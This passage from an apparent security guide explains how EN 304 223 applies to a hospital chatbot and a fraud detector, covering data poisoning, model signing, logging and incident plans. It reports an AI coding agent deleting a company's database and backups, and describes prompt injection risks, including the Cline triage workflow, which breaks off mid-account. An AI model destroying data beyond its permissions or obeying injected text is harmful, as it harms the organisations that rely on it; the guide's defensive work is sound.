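| 4. Choose the supplier (weeks 9–12) | Purchasing department | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7, 5.2.2-6, 5.2.3-3 | The contract rules out training on patients' messages and covers deletion and notice of model changes | Supplier assessment; model evaluation; contract; revised threat model |
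| 5. Build (weeks 13–20) | Lead developer | 5.1.2-6, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-3 | The chatbot's account cannot open medical records, and the development environment contains only invented patients | Export of permissions; design documents |
| 6. Test (weeks 21–24) | Head of IT security, with an outside tester | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2, 5.2.5-2.1 | The results meet the criteria from stage 3 | Test scripts and results; list of remaining risks |
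| 7. Prepare staff and patients (weeks 25–26) | Head of outpatient services | 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5 | Receptionists have finished their training, and staff have switched the chatbot off and restored it in a rehearsal | Patient notice; disclosure policy; notes of the rehearsal |
| 8. Limited release (weeks 27–30) | Hospital management | 5.4.2-1 | The logs are complete, and no serious problem remains open | Logs; signed release decision |
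| 9. Full release and monitoring (from week 31) | IT operations | 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4, 5.4.1-1, 5.2.3-4 | No next stage until a major change or retirement | Reviews of logs; update notices |

Deciding what the chatbot is for in stage 1 affects which staff the hospital will need months later. In NCSC-IE's example, a government department decides during design that its chatbot will answer citizens' questions but never determine what they are entitled to. The hospital could similarly limit its chatbot to general advice with a link to the source. If it wanted the chatbot to judge how urgently a patient needs care, ETSI's guide would have human reviewers see the reasons for each decision and be able to change it. The hospital would have to find those reviewers before stage 7.

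The chatbot needs permission to change appointments, unlike the shop's chatbot in the previous section, which could only read orders. ETSI considers it enough for staff to be able to cancel appointments a chatbot has made, because the impact is low to moderate. It also suggests asking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order. The chatbot might cancel a patient's old appointment before securing a new one, which could leave the patient with neither. The team can prevent this by making the booking system release the old appointment only after it has confirmed the new one. This rule is easy to add at stage 5, but only if someone asked about the order at stage 3.

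If a check fails, the team has to go back to an earlier stage. Suppose the supplier refuses at stage 4 to rule out training on patients' messages. The hospital chooses another supplier, whose model also accepts photographs, and the team spends a few days adding photographs to the threat model. If the hospital had left the contract until after the tests, it would also have had to adapt the chatbot to the new model and repeat the tests.

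Some stages can overlap. For example, the hospital can draft its notice on how it uses patients' data as soon as it has signed the contract. Tests can also lead to changes in the design, and NCSC-IE describes design as a process that needs continuous adjustment. A team that adds functions every few weeks can repeat the checks on a smaller scale each time.

During the limited release, only the receptionists use the chatbot, to help them answer patients' calls. They are likely to notice a wrong clinic or an impossible appointment that a patient might miss. In one NCSC-IE scenario, a government department also starts with its own staff before giving the public access, and its steering group approves each step. The limited release lasts four weeks, like the trial in NCSC-IE's other scenario, in which a department of about 500 people introduces a bought-in writing assistant.

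### A system that is already in use

Suppose the hospital's physiotherapy department has been running its own chatbot for a year without telling IT. NCSC-IE calls such unauthorised use "Shadow AI" and advises public bodies to look for it. The hospital cannot start with stage 1, because patients are already using the chatbot and attackers can reach it.

The hospital should begin with an inventory and logging. The inventory shows what the chatbot consists of, what it connects to and who is responsible for it. Logging should not wait until the inventory is complete, because every day without logs leaves a gap in the record. The team should also copy the current prompts, settings and permissions and note the model version. The hospital can use this copy to identify later changes, but it does not prove that nobody had already tampered with the system.

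Next, the team does a gap analysis, recording for each of the 72 provisions whether the chatbot meets it, on what evidence, and what is missing. It then ranks the gaps by the harm they could cause and how easily an attacker could exploit them. The hospital should fix dangerous problems without waiting for this ranking. For example, if the inventory shows that the chatbot can open every patient's record, the hospital should remove that permission the same day.

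The rest of the work follows roughly the same order as before, starting with a threat model. The hospital may have to wait until the supplier's contract is renewed to get better terms. It should also make the assessment under 5.1.2-1, even though it is late, because it may conclude that an online form would serve the patients just as well and retire the chatbot.

Some of the lost evidence cannot be recovered. It is more honest to record what is missing and the date from which records exist than to reconstruct a history from memory. ETSI allows a System Operator to use a poorly documented model only if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, applies controls and shares the justification with End-users. This does not help a Developer that trained its own model on public data and kept no record of the sources. Provision 5.2.4-2 makes no exception for older models, so the Developer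 may have to retrain the model on data it can trace, or accept that it does not conform.

### A team of a few people

A small team can do the work in the same order with much less paperwork. In ETSI's guide, the small organisation that publishes a model openly uses a wiki page to describe how it carries out risk assessments, instead of adopting a formal risk management framework. If a supplier has no documents on its compliance with ETSI's requirements, the team reads whatever the supplier has published and notes its findings on another wiki page. Most wikis keep dated earlier versions of each page, which helps provide evidence of compliance.

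The team can use the wiki page in place of the framework, but it still has to assess its own system under 5.1.2-1. A page that only explains the method would not meet that requirement. ETSI also excuses small organisations from formally reviewing the threat model before each major deployment and suggests reusable templates in free drawing tools instead. For training, small teams can rely on coding standards, code reviews and mentoring. The example policy on reporting vulnerabilities consists of a contact address and a promise to respond within 48 hours.

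Three people launching a simple chatbot could start the version history and write up the decision on the first day. They could draw the inventory and the threat model on one page on the second day, and then check the supplier's terms before building anything. This might take two weeks, excluding the building work, though that figure is again only an illustration. If they buy a finished product, they will have even less to do. NCSC-IE's department, for example, records the settings for its bought-in assistant on a single page.

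A small team will find it harder to check its own work, because the person who wrote the prompt may also run the tests and approve the release. ETSI suggests inviting experts from the open-source community to look for weaknesses and paying outside specialists if the budget allows. If neither is possible, a colleague who did not build the chatbot could spend a day trying to break it, guided by the threat model.

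## What has to be done while the system is being built?

The technical work of building a secure system falls mainly under Principle 2 of EN 304 223, on secure design, and Principles 4 to 8, which cover human responsibility, assets, infrastructure, the supply chain and documentation. An invented software company, based on the fraud detector scenario in ETSI's implementation guide (2025), serves as an example. The company downloads an openly available classification model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on payment records and sells it to banks as a fraud detector. Most of the banks send their payment data to the company's API, while two run the model on their own computers.

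### Inventory and version control

Provision 5.2.1-1 requires Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these depend on each other. Besides the servers, programs and licences that an ordinary software company would list, the fraud company lists the model it downloaded, every version it has trained, the datasets, the training settings and the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. A chatbot's owner would add its system prompts and the documents it looks up.

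ETSI suggests keeping a register of each model's version, source, training datasets and any retraining. The links between these entries matter most when something goes wrong, because they let the company find, for example, which models a faulty dataset affected. It could not work that out from version numbers alone.

Provision 5.2.1-2 requires the same three groups to have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets and to manage versions. Developers usually keep code and prompts in a version control program such as Git. Model files are often too large for that, so companies put them in a model registry, a database that stores every version with its details. Each version needs a name that is never reused for another file. A name like "fraud-model-latest" doesn't work because it refers to different contents after every release.

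ETSI also suggests allowing only an automated pipeline to change models and data, with an alert if anyone changes them another way. For the audit trail that provision 5.1.2-3 requires, it advises using storage for critical systems that does not allow entries to be changed once written. An intruder with an administrator's password could then add false entries but could not erase the real ones.

### Separate environments and limited access

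Developers must create dedicated environments for development and tuning and keep them separate with technical controls (provision 5.2.2-3). Non-public training data may be present only in these environments. In the fraud company, the payment records stay in the training environment, and the live servers receive only the finished model. An intruder is more likely to get into the live servers first because they accept requests from outside. The model can still reveal facts about its training data through its answers.

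For everyday development, ETSI suggests using anonymised or synthetic payment data. A chatbot team can use a different connection to the model for each environment and test with made-up documents. A small team can separate its environments with containers, which isolate programs from each other on the same machine.

Developers and System Operators also have to evaluate who can access their models, data and pipelines. In ETSI's example, data scientists can read the training data and machine-learning engineers can tune the model, but neither role gets more access than it needs. An employee who could edit the data, train the model and release it could plant a weakness without anyone else seeing the change.

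The company also limits requests to its API, but ETSI's guide gives no number, suggesting only "X requests per minute per user". A rival can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, as the valuation company found. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif describes three AI laboratories that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with a leading model and copy its abilities. On those figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 messages, which many ordinary customers would exceed.

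The fraud company therefore also looks for suspicious patterns. A customer who submits the same payment 40 times, changing the amount slightly each time, may be searching for the highest sum that does not raise an alarm. The API can also return "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact score, as ETSI suggests, so that an attacker learns less from each query.

### Suppliers and bought-in models

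ANSSI divides the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. The fraud company depends on outsiders for all three because it rents chips, downloads its starting model and takes some of its data from public websites. Provision 5.1.2-4 requires it to assess the security risks of each external component, and 5.1.2-7 requires a due diligence assessment of each external provider.

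Because a downloaded model file can carry an attacker's code, ETSI advises Developers to scan it, store the approved file in an internal repository and use only approved files in production. For known vulnerabilities in third-party software, ETSI gives example deadlines of 48 hours for critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for the rest.

Under provision 5.2.3-3, Developers and System Operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The fraud company can repeat the publisher's test to check that it gets the same score, and then test the model on its own payments. In its guide, ETSI lets chatbot companies consult other people's evaluations instead. An assessor could object that a company that only reads published results has not re-run any evaluations.

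Some models come with almost no documentation. In one of ETSI's examples, a vendor finds a fraud-detection model on a public website that raises fewer false alarms than any competitor, but the publisher cannot say how it was made. The vendor may still use the model if it follows the procedure for poorly documented models in the previous section (provisions 5.2.3-2 to 5.2.3-2.2). ETSI's example controls include releasing the model only for low-risk cases at first and hiring former members of its development team to help with tests. These measures reduce the risk, but the vendor still does not know what data the model was trained on.

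### Checking the data

Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators have to check and clean the data they have access to, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to feedback (provision 5.2.1-4.1). The fraud company removes duplicates, impossible dates and payments with missing amounts.

ETSI's technical report TR 104 180 could help in setting acceptance criteria for data. As Markovic (2026) explains in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, the report defines 18 metrics in four groups: basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. The researchers applied the metrics to aircraft engine readings, which did well, and to US census data, which did not. In the census data, age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some people, and some personal information was in plain text. The researchers also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset.

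Poisoned data could still get good scores. The payments that the gang in the first section marked as genuine would be complete, consistent and up to date, and only the label would be false. The company can make such poisoning harder by ignoring labels from newly opened accounts. It can also compare each download of a public source with the previous one and look into any group of payments whose labels have changed. It cannot check the training data of the model it downloaded, because it never had access to it.

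### What a hash shows

The two banks that run the model themselves can check that they received the right file by using the hash the company publishes. The company calculates the hash with a standard method such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Each bank runs the same calculation on the file it downloaded and compares the results. A single altered weight would make the two codes differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 code.

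The hash does not show who made the file. Anyone can calculate one, so an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash, and the replaced file will still pass the bank's check. ETSI suggests publishing hashes in several places, such as the website, the code repository and the site that hosts the model. If the bank checks more than one, an intruder would have to change them all to be sure of going unnoticed.

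A valid hash does not show that the model was sound to begin with. If the company trained the model on poisoned data, the file will still have a valid hash. The check also covers only the moment when the bank runs it, so the bank should repeat it whenever it loads the model.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software calculates a signature from the model's hash and the private key. The bank can check the signature with the public key but cannot use that key to create a signature. The bank also needs a reliable way to confirm that the public key belongs to the company.

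A model usually consists of several files, including the weights and the settings. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe a format they developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing these files together. The signing program lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so a change to any file makes the signature check fail. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

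Companies can use their existing keys and certificates with this format, but a thief who steals a long-lived key can sign models in the company's name. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends another method. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that is tied to the identity of the developer or training program and is valid just long enough to sign one model. A log records the signature and certificate, so the company can notice if an insider releases a model under its name. OpenSSF advises users to check signatures when a model is uploaded to a hosting site, when they deploy it and when they use it to build another model. The last check applies to the fraud company when it downloads its starting model, if the publisher signed it.

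Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports work to integrate the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the program that creates the signatures, was still labelled "Alpha" in its October 2025 release, although Maruseac and colleagues had called the format ready for adoption in June. The banks could reasonably ask for signatures and keep plain hashes as a fallback.

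A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Maruseac and colleagues go too far when they say that the format also lets organisations verify the "trustworthiness" of models, because a company that does not know its data was poisoned will still sign the poisoned model.

### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials lists the libraries in a product with their versions. When somebody discovers a flaw in a library, the company can search its lists to find the affected products. ETSI noted in 2025 that such lists left out models and datasets, and that machine-learning bills of materials, which include them, were an emerging field. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) bases its outline of a model bill of materials on version 1.7 of CycloneDX, a format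 from OWASP. It also refers to SPDX 3.0, a Linux Foundation format. For the fraud detector, the model bill of materials would include the downloaded model, the training and test datasets, and the model's structure and accuracy.

Many bills of materials for AI systems contain little about the AI itself. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined bills of materials generated from public repositories on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The generated lists had all the required structure but limited AI-specific documentation. A program can't recover the name of a dataset that the publisher never wrote down. A bank that asks its suppliers for a bill of materials should therefore specify which fields they must complete.

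Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's origins without cryptographic proof. Developers can sign this record, as ETSI suggests, but a signature only protects it from later changes. If an engineer forgets a dataset, the company will sign an incomplete record.

Build records reduce this problem because a program writes them. Each time the company trains a model, the training system can record the version of the code, the hashes of the starting model and datasets, the settings, the time and the hash of the result. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains that ETSI cites in its guide, defines three levels for such records. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to sign it. The highest also requires that the build steps have no access to the signing key, so that even a dishonest engineer would find it hard to forge a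 record.

A detailed list can help attackers too. If the fraud company published the names of its public data sources, a gang would know which websites to tamper with. ETSI recommends dividing the entries into public and private ones, strictly controlling access to the private ones, and choosing what to include by "suitability" instead of completeness. The company still needs a comprehensive inventory under EN 304 223, but it doesn't have to share all of it.

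### Tracing a poisoned source

One of the fraud company's sources is a public collection of example payments that volunteers have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. On 9 June the volunteers announce that someone tampered with the collection between 3 and 17 March. The intruder relabelled 1,800 fraudulent payments as genuine. Each was a small gift card purchase followed within an hour by a large transfer.

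The company first checks its download log, which shows that it copied the collection on 12 February, 10 March and 12 May, so only the March copy is suspect. It compares that copy, which it kept, with the repaired collection and finds the 1,800 false labels. It then uses the version history of its datasets to find which training sets included the March copy, and its model register to find which models were trained on those sets.

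| Version | Trained | Copy of the public collection | Training started from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20 February | 12 February | Downloaded model | Clean |
| 4.1 | 25 March | 10 March | Downloaded model | Affected |
| 4.2 | 22 April | 10 March | Downloaded model | Affected |
| 4.3 | 20 May | 12 May | Version 4.2 | Affected |
| 5.0 | 4 June | 12 May | Downloaded model | Clean, but still in testing |

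The company would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the training dates alone. It trained version 4.2 five weeks after the volunteers had repaired the collection, but reused the old copy. It built version 4.3 by training version 4.2 further on a clean copy, so version 4.3 may have inherited whatever 4.2 had learned from the old one.

The company's own servers run version 4.3. One of the two banks with its own copy isn't sure which version it has, because an employee renamed the file. The bank calculates the file's hash, and the company finds the same hash in its register beside version 4.1.

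The company goes back to version 4.0 while it finishes testing 5.0. ETSI recommends keeping backups of the latest clean dataset and model for such cases. Version 4.0 was not trained on the fraud patterns that have appeared since February, so the company also adds a simple rule that flags a large transfer made soon after a gift card purchase.

These records identify the versions that were exposed to the false labels, but only a test can show whether a model learned to let the pattern through. For example, the company might have removed some of the altered payments when it cleaned the data, or 1,800 might have been too few to affect the model.

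The search depended on the download dates, which ETSI recommends recording but does not require. Without them, the company would have known that all five versions had used the collection, but not which ones had used a copy downloaded during the two weeks in March. It would have had to treat all five as suspect, with no clean version to go back to.

The company's records go back only as far as the downloaded model. If the model's publisher had also used the volunteers' collection in March, all five versions could be affected. To find out, the company would have to ask the publisher, which may not have kept a log.

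### People as a security control

The company learned of the poisoning from the volunteers. The banks' fraud analysts might have noticed it earlier, but only if the system had been designed to let them. They normally review the payments that the detector flags, and a poisoned detector does not flag the gang's payments.

Principle 4 consists mostly of recommendations, such as building in the means for human oversight and making outputs easy to assess. Its only requirement, provision 5.1.4-3, applies where human oversight is a risk control. In that case, Developers or System Operators must design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through that oversight. For example, if the company's threat model relies on an analyst to catch certain attacks, the analyst's screen is no longer optional.

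The type of human oversight depends on how serious a mistake would be. Staff only need to be able to cancel the appointments that a chatbot books, but in ETSI's guide an employee has to approve each personalised package before the chatbot offers it to a customer. For a fraud detector, ETSI suggests listing the riskiest payments first and showing which factors raised each payment's risk score. It also warns against designs that get people used to clicking "approve".

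The analysts' workload matters as much as the design. Suppose a bank's detector flags 400 payments a day and its two analysts each spend seven hours a day on reviews, which gives them about two minutes per payment. A gang could send a few hundred unusual but harmless payments to cut that to one minute and hide a real fraud among them. The company could add an alert for sudden growth in the queue.

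To verify the control, ETSI recommends testing whether reviewers can tell real fraud from false alarms. The bank could put 50 payments with known answers into the queue each month and require analysts to judge at least 45 correctly. Analysts also need to see some of the payments the detector has let through, so that they can find attacks it misses. Random sampling would be slow. If one payment in 10,000 belongs to the gang, an analyst who checks 100 a day will find one about every 100 days. Analysts would find them sooner by starting from customers' complaints and looking for what the missed payments have in common.

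### Shared chips

The fraud company trains its models on rented AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. Cloud providers often divide one chip among several customers. If the customers are badly separated, one could read another's data from the chip's memory. EN 304 223 covers this only briefly, and TS 104 033 goes into more detail. ETSI wrote TS 104 033 for designers of computing platforms in data centres and in edge computing, where the machines are close to the source of the data.

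| Subject | Required of the platform | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | No remote access with full administrator ("root") privileges; external physical interfaces disabled after manufacture | |
| Stored and transmitted models and data | Confidentiality; no tenant can reach another's content | Each tenant manages its own keys; tenants cannot easily tell who else is there |
| Shared chips | Only the tenant can use the capacity allocated to it, and no tenant exceeds its quota | Isolation in hardware instead of software |
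| Interrupted training | Detection of faults in chips, servers and networks; training resumes after recovery | |
| Logs | Storage with restricted access, including for administrators | Cryptographic checks for changes, with alerts |
| Model files | | Integrity check before the model is used |
| Model bill of materials | Protected keys and a proof for each record, if the platform offers the service | Offering the service |

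Hardware isolation gives each tenant its own part of the chip's computing units and memory. Software can also keep tenants apart, for example by having them take turns, but a flaw in the software could expose one tenant's data to another. ETSI only recommends hardware isolation, so a platform can conform without it, and the company has to ask its provider which method it uses.

The bill-of-materials service would strengthen the company's training records. The training program sends the platform details of the starting model, the datasets and the training server. The platform calculates a hash or signature with a key that the company does not control, and returns a proof. If an employee later removed a dataset from the record, the proof would no longer match. The proof would not reveal an entry that was already false when the company submitted it. ETSI leaves the format of the proof open,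 so each platform can use its own, and says the format must be standardised before these bills of materials can be widely used.

Recovering interrupted training protects against crashes and attacks on the platform. It would not have helped in March, because training would have resumed on the same poisoned data.

ETSI treats the platform as a System Operator under EN 304 223 but says only that it "should" support that standard's requirements. Conforming to TS 104 033 therefore does not show that a provider meets EN 304 223. The fraud company can write the missing points, such as hardware isolation and control of its own keys, into the contract.

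### Operators that rent a model

The hospital from the previous section uses its chatbot's model through a supplier's API and never receives the model file. It can keep an inventory, limit permissions, record changes to its prompts and check the leaflets that the chatbot looks up. It can also re-run evaluations by sending test questions through the API. It depends on the supplier for the measures below.

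| Provision | What the hospital cannot do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-2, sources of public training data | See what the model learned from | A summary of sources and dates, and a promise to report poisoning |
| 5.2.1-4.1, data checks | Check anything except its own data and users' messages | A description of the supplier's checks |
| 5.2.1-4.2 and 5.2.2-3, protection of weights and separate training environments | Inspect the supplier's machines | Audit reports or other evidence that the supplier follows EN 304 223 |
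| 5.2.4-1.2, hashes | Calculate a hash, since it has no file | Fixed version names and notice of every change |
| 5.2.1-3.1, return to a known good state | Restore an old model that the supplier has withdrawn | A minimum period during which old versions stay available |

Most of these provisions apply to Developers, so the supplier, not the hospital, has to meet them. The hospital's duty is to assess the supplier. But the recommendation on returning to a known good state applies to System Operators. ETSI suggests that chatbot companies back up their prompts, reference documents and settings, but restoring them brings back the chatbot's old behaviour only if the old model is still available.

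The supplier must tell the hospital how it uses and stores patients' data, which threats it could not resolve, and whatever the hospital needs to write guidance for patients. However, ETSI only recommends that Developers pass on their design documentation, including the sources of training data, so a supplier could refuse and still conform. The hospital would then have to find another supplier or use the procedure for poorly documented models, which would include telling patients about the gaps. In ETSI's example, a chatbot company keeps a poorly documented model because it handles many languages better than the alternatives, and supports the decision with test results.

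The version name in the fourth row is also an unverified claim by the supplier. According to Sharif, no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version. If the supplier replaced the model without changing its name, the hospital could detect the change only from the answers.

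## What has to be done while the system is in use and when it is retired?

Once a system is in use, its operator learns about most faults and attacks from the system's behaviour. Principles 10 to 13 of EN 304 223 cover communication with users, updates, monitoring and disposal. Several provisions under Principles 5 and 6 add recovery plans, incident plans and a policy for handling reports from outsiders, and nearly all of this work depends on good logs.

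### What to log

Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but it does not specify which ones. An ordinary web server's log shows that somebody opened a page at 14:02 and that the page loaded. That is too little for a chatbot, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day. The table shows what the hospital from the previous sections could record.

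| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| User action | A patient logs in at 14:02 and starts conversation 88310 | Who used the chatbot, and whether one account opened 40 conversations in an hour |
| Input | The patient's message and the leaflet passages that reached the model | Whether the text contained hidden instructions |
| Output | The chatbot's reply | What advice the patient received |
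| Tool call (a request from the model to another program) | A request to release the appointment on Tuesday at 10:40, and the booking system's response | What changed in the booking system, which may differ from the reply |
| Versions | Model version, system prompt 17, leaflet collection of 3 May | Which change came before the fault |
| Staff action | An engineer edits the system prompt | Whether the cause was inside the hospital |

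The record of tool calls should come from the booking system or the program that connects it to the model, because a chatbot can tell a patient that it has moved an appointment without having sent the request.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, if the hospital's booking system never confirms a new appointment, the log should show that the confirmation is missing.

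Under the draft, which CEN plans to publish in May 2027, logs should let a provider or an authority reconstruct how the system was functioning. The hospital can make this an acceptance criterion. Every three months, an employee who did not build the chatbot picks five old conversations and works out from the logs which model, prompt and leaflets produced each answer and what happened in the booking system. The logs pass if the employee succeeds with all five. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is also being developed. Leon Smith (2026) noted in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither text was final.

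### Privacy and retention

Patients type symptoms, names and addresses into a chatbot, so its logs can become the most sensitive data in the system. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes how 302.ai, a company that resells access to chatbots, left a storage area open to the public. It contained more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the replies, some of which included dates of birth and home addresses. The researchers who found the files had no evidence that criminals had copied them.

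For chatbots, ETSI advises operators to log details such as times, session numbers and response times, and to omit the full text unless they anonymise it or need it for troubleshooting. Omitting the text protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of a prompt injection. The log would record that conversation 88310 lasted six minutes and ended in a cancellation, but not the sentence that caused it. The troubleshooting exception helps only if someone notices the problem at the time.

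The hospital could keep two logs. One would hold the full conversations, encrypted, and a program would delete each conversation after 30 days unless someone had marked it for investigation. Only two named employees could open this log, and the system would record each time they did. The other log would hold the times, versions and tool calls, without the text, for longer. The hospital has to explain this to patients, because provision 5.3.1-1 requires operators to tell End-users how they use and store data, including whether employees read it.

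In ETSI's examples, a chatbot company keeps its logs for one year and the small publisher of an open model keeps them for six months. It is better to base the period on how long an attack could go unnoticed. In another ETSI example, the authorities tell a chatbot company that somebody has been misusing its service for misinformation for the past six months. If the company deleted its logs after six months, it would lose another day of logs from the start of the campaign with each day it spent investigating. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require operators to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. That could take years for wrong health advice, so the hospital might keep its log of health answers longer than its log of bookings.

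### Attack or drift?

Data also drifts, meaning that it changes without anybody intending harm. For example, patients ask more about flu in winter, and bank customers start paying in new ways. Drift and attacks can set off the same alarm but need opposite responses. A fraud detector needs training on recent payments when customers' habits change, but if a gang has manipulated those payments, that training would teach the detector to accept them.

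ETSI gives the example of an alert that goes off when a fraud detector suddenly flags an unusually high number of payments. Reviewers then determine whether the cause is a change in the data, drift or an attacker, but ETSI leaves the method to the operator.

The fraud company could start by running a fixed set of 2,000 past payments, whose correct classification it knows, through the live detector every night. If the results change, the detector itself has changed, through an update, a new threshold or tampering, and the version history should help show which. If the results stay the same, the cause probably lies in the incoming payments, and the company then checks where the unusual ones come from. Shopping habits tend to change at many banks at once, while an attacker's payments are more likely to come from a limited group of accounts and to benefit somebody.

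Suppose one bank's detector flags 520 payments on the last Friday in November instead of the usual 400. The number of payments has also risen by 30%, the other banks report the same, and the nightly results have not changed, so the cause is the November sales. In January, the number of flagged payments at the same bank falls from 400 to 340 over three weeks, although customers are making as many payments as before. Customers' complaints about fraud are rising, and most of the payments they dispute went to accounts opened after Christmas. The company should treat this as an attack and stop using the bank's recent data for training.

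Both of ETSI's alerts for the fraud detector respond to a rise in flagged payments. A successful attack would more likely reduce the number of flagged payments, so the company needs an alert for that too. It should also track the detector's accuracy, as ETSI suggests, but it can calculate that only after customers have noticed and reported the fraud.

These checks can fail. Testing on the 2,000 payments can show that the detector has learned to ignore a new pattern only if the set contains that pattern. A gang can also change its payments so slowly that the change looks like drift. If the review is inconclusive, the company can keep using the detector trained on the old data for a few more weeks while it investigates, though it will miss some new kinds of fraud.

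In ETSI's chatbot example, the company does nothing about drift because it does not train the model on users' prompts. The hospital should instead run 100 fixed questions every night, which would help it notice if its supplier had replaced the model. ETSI also suggests tracking how many conversations need a human, since a rising number can show that a chatbot is gradually getting worse.

An operator that skips these recommended checks (provisions 5.4.2-2 to 5.4.2-4) will probably hear about an attack from its victims.

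### Repairing a model

The libraries and web pages around a model need the same patches as any other software, and ETSI's example company installs them weekly. A weakness in the model itself often has no patch, so provision 5.4.1-1 requires Developers to provide security updates only "where possible". Under provision 5.4.1-1.1, Developers also need other ways to reduce the risk, particularly where no update is available.

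Retraining is the closest equivalent to a software patch, but it is slow and expensive and can cause unintended changes in behaviour. Filters on inputs or outputs are quicker to install, but they mainly stop anticipated kinds of attack. Reducing the system's permissions limits the damage whatever the model does. If none of these is enough, the operator can withdraw the function or the whole system.

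The hospital cannot retrain a rented model, so it has to rely on filters, permissions and withdrawal. ETSI's chatbot examples also leave the model unchanged. One company stops its recruitment chatbot from accepting Word documents, and another switches off its chatbot's e-mail function after an attacker has abused it. If a system is too old to update, ETSI suggests isolating it from the rest of the network and watching it more closely.

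### Telling users about updates

Repairs can remove functions that people use, so System Operators must explain security updates to End-users (provision 5.3.1-2.2), besides giving advance notice of model updates (5.2.3-4). ETSI suggests letting users try the new version for at least a month, in addition to the month's notice.

A month's notice is too long if attackers are already exploiting a weakness. Provision 5.2.3-4 sets no minimum notice period, so the hospital could announce in the afternoon that it will update the chatbot that night and that some answers may change. The notice should not describe the weakness, because an attacker could use the description before the update is in place. The hospital can publish a full explanation the next day.

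Operators must also give End-users guidance that covers the system's limitations and likely failures (provision 5.3.1-2.1). The hospital can state on the chat page that the chatbot may misunderstand complicated questions and that patients with urgent symptoms should telephone.

Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends, but does not require, that Developers and System Operators help people contain the effects of an incident and agree the process in their contracts with End-users. Contracts suit the fraud company, whose customers are banks. ETSI's example is having specialists ready to explain a surge of false alarms and help the banks adjust their thresholds. Patients normally sign no contract for a chatbot, so the hospital would have to publish its promise of help instead.

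*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is a good model for such help. An intruder had added malicious code to version 1.84.0 of the extension, an AI coding assistant, but an error in the code kept it from running. AWS withdrew the version, released a clean one and told customers to replace every copy, including modified ones. It also published the hash of the bad version, which customers could use to search their computers for it.

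### Incident plans and a known good state

Provision 5.2.2-5 requires an incident management plan, which covers what staff do during an attack, and a recovery plan, which covers how they return to normal service. Under provision 5.2.1-3, operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI.

The hospital's incident plan should name the people who can switch off the chatbot at any hour, including a receptionist on the night shift. Staff should copy the logs, prompts and settings before restoring anything, because restoring can overwrite the evidence. After a break-in, they also need to replace passwords and keys and check that the old ones no longer work.

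A plan is of little use if nobody sees the alerts. After intruders broke into its systems, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also rebuilt the affected machines instead of trying to clean them.

Patients still need appointments while the chatbot is off. ETSI suggests switching to another model supplier or, if that is impossible, to prewritten messages. The hospital should test the second supplier's model in advance, since a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another. Prewritten messages and a telephone number are safer than a second model, but the hospital needs enough receptionists to answer the calls.

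A known good state is an earlier combination of model, data, prompts and settings that the organisation has reason to trust. The hospital may have made its most recent backup after an attacker altered the system, so it needs several older copies and records that show which of them predate the attack. ETSI acknowledges that restoring an earlier state is not always possible and that the organisation may have to train a new model.

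The hospital should also keep at least one backup copy that none of the chatbot's accounts can change or delete. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete both the live database of a company called PocketOS and its volume-level backups. To test the protected copy, staff can restore it on a separate machine twice a year and check that the 100 fixed questions get acceptable answers.

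### The Cline incident

The policy on reporting vulnerabilities (provision 5.2.2-4) matters because outsiders often find weaknesses before the operator does. In the case below, an outsider reported a weakness and the company did not act on it.

On 21 December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, began using an AI model to sort problem reports submitted on its public GitHub page. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the model could run commands on the machine that processed the reports. This exposed the workflow to prompt injection and put the credentials for publishing Cline's software at risk.

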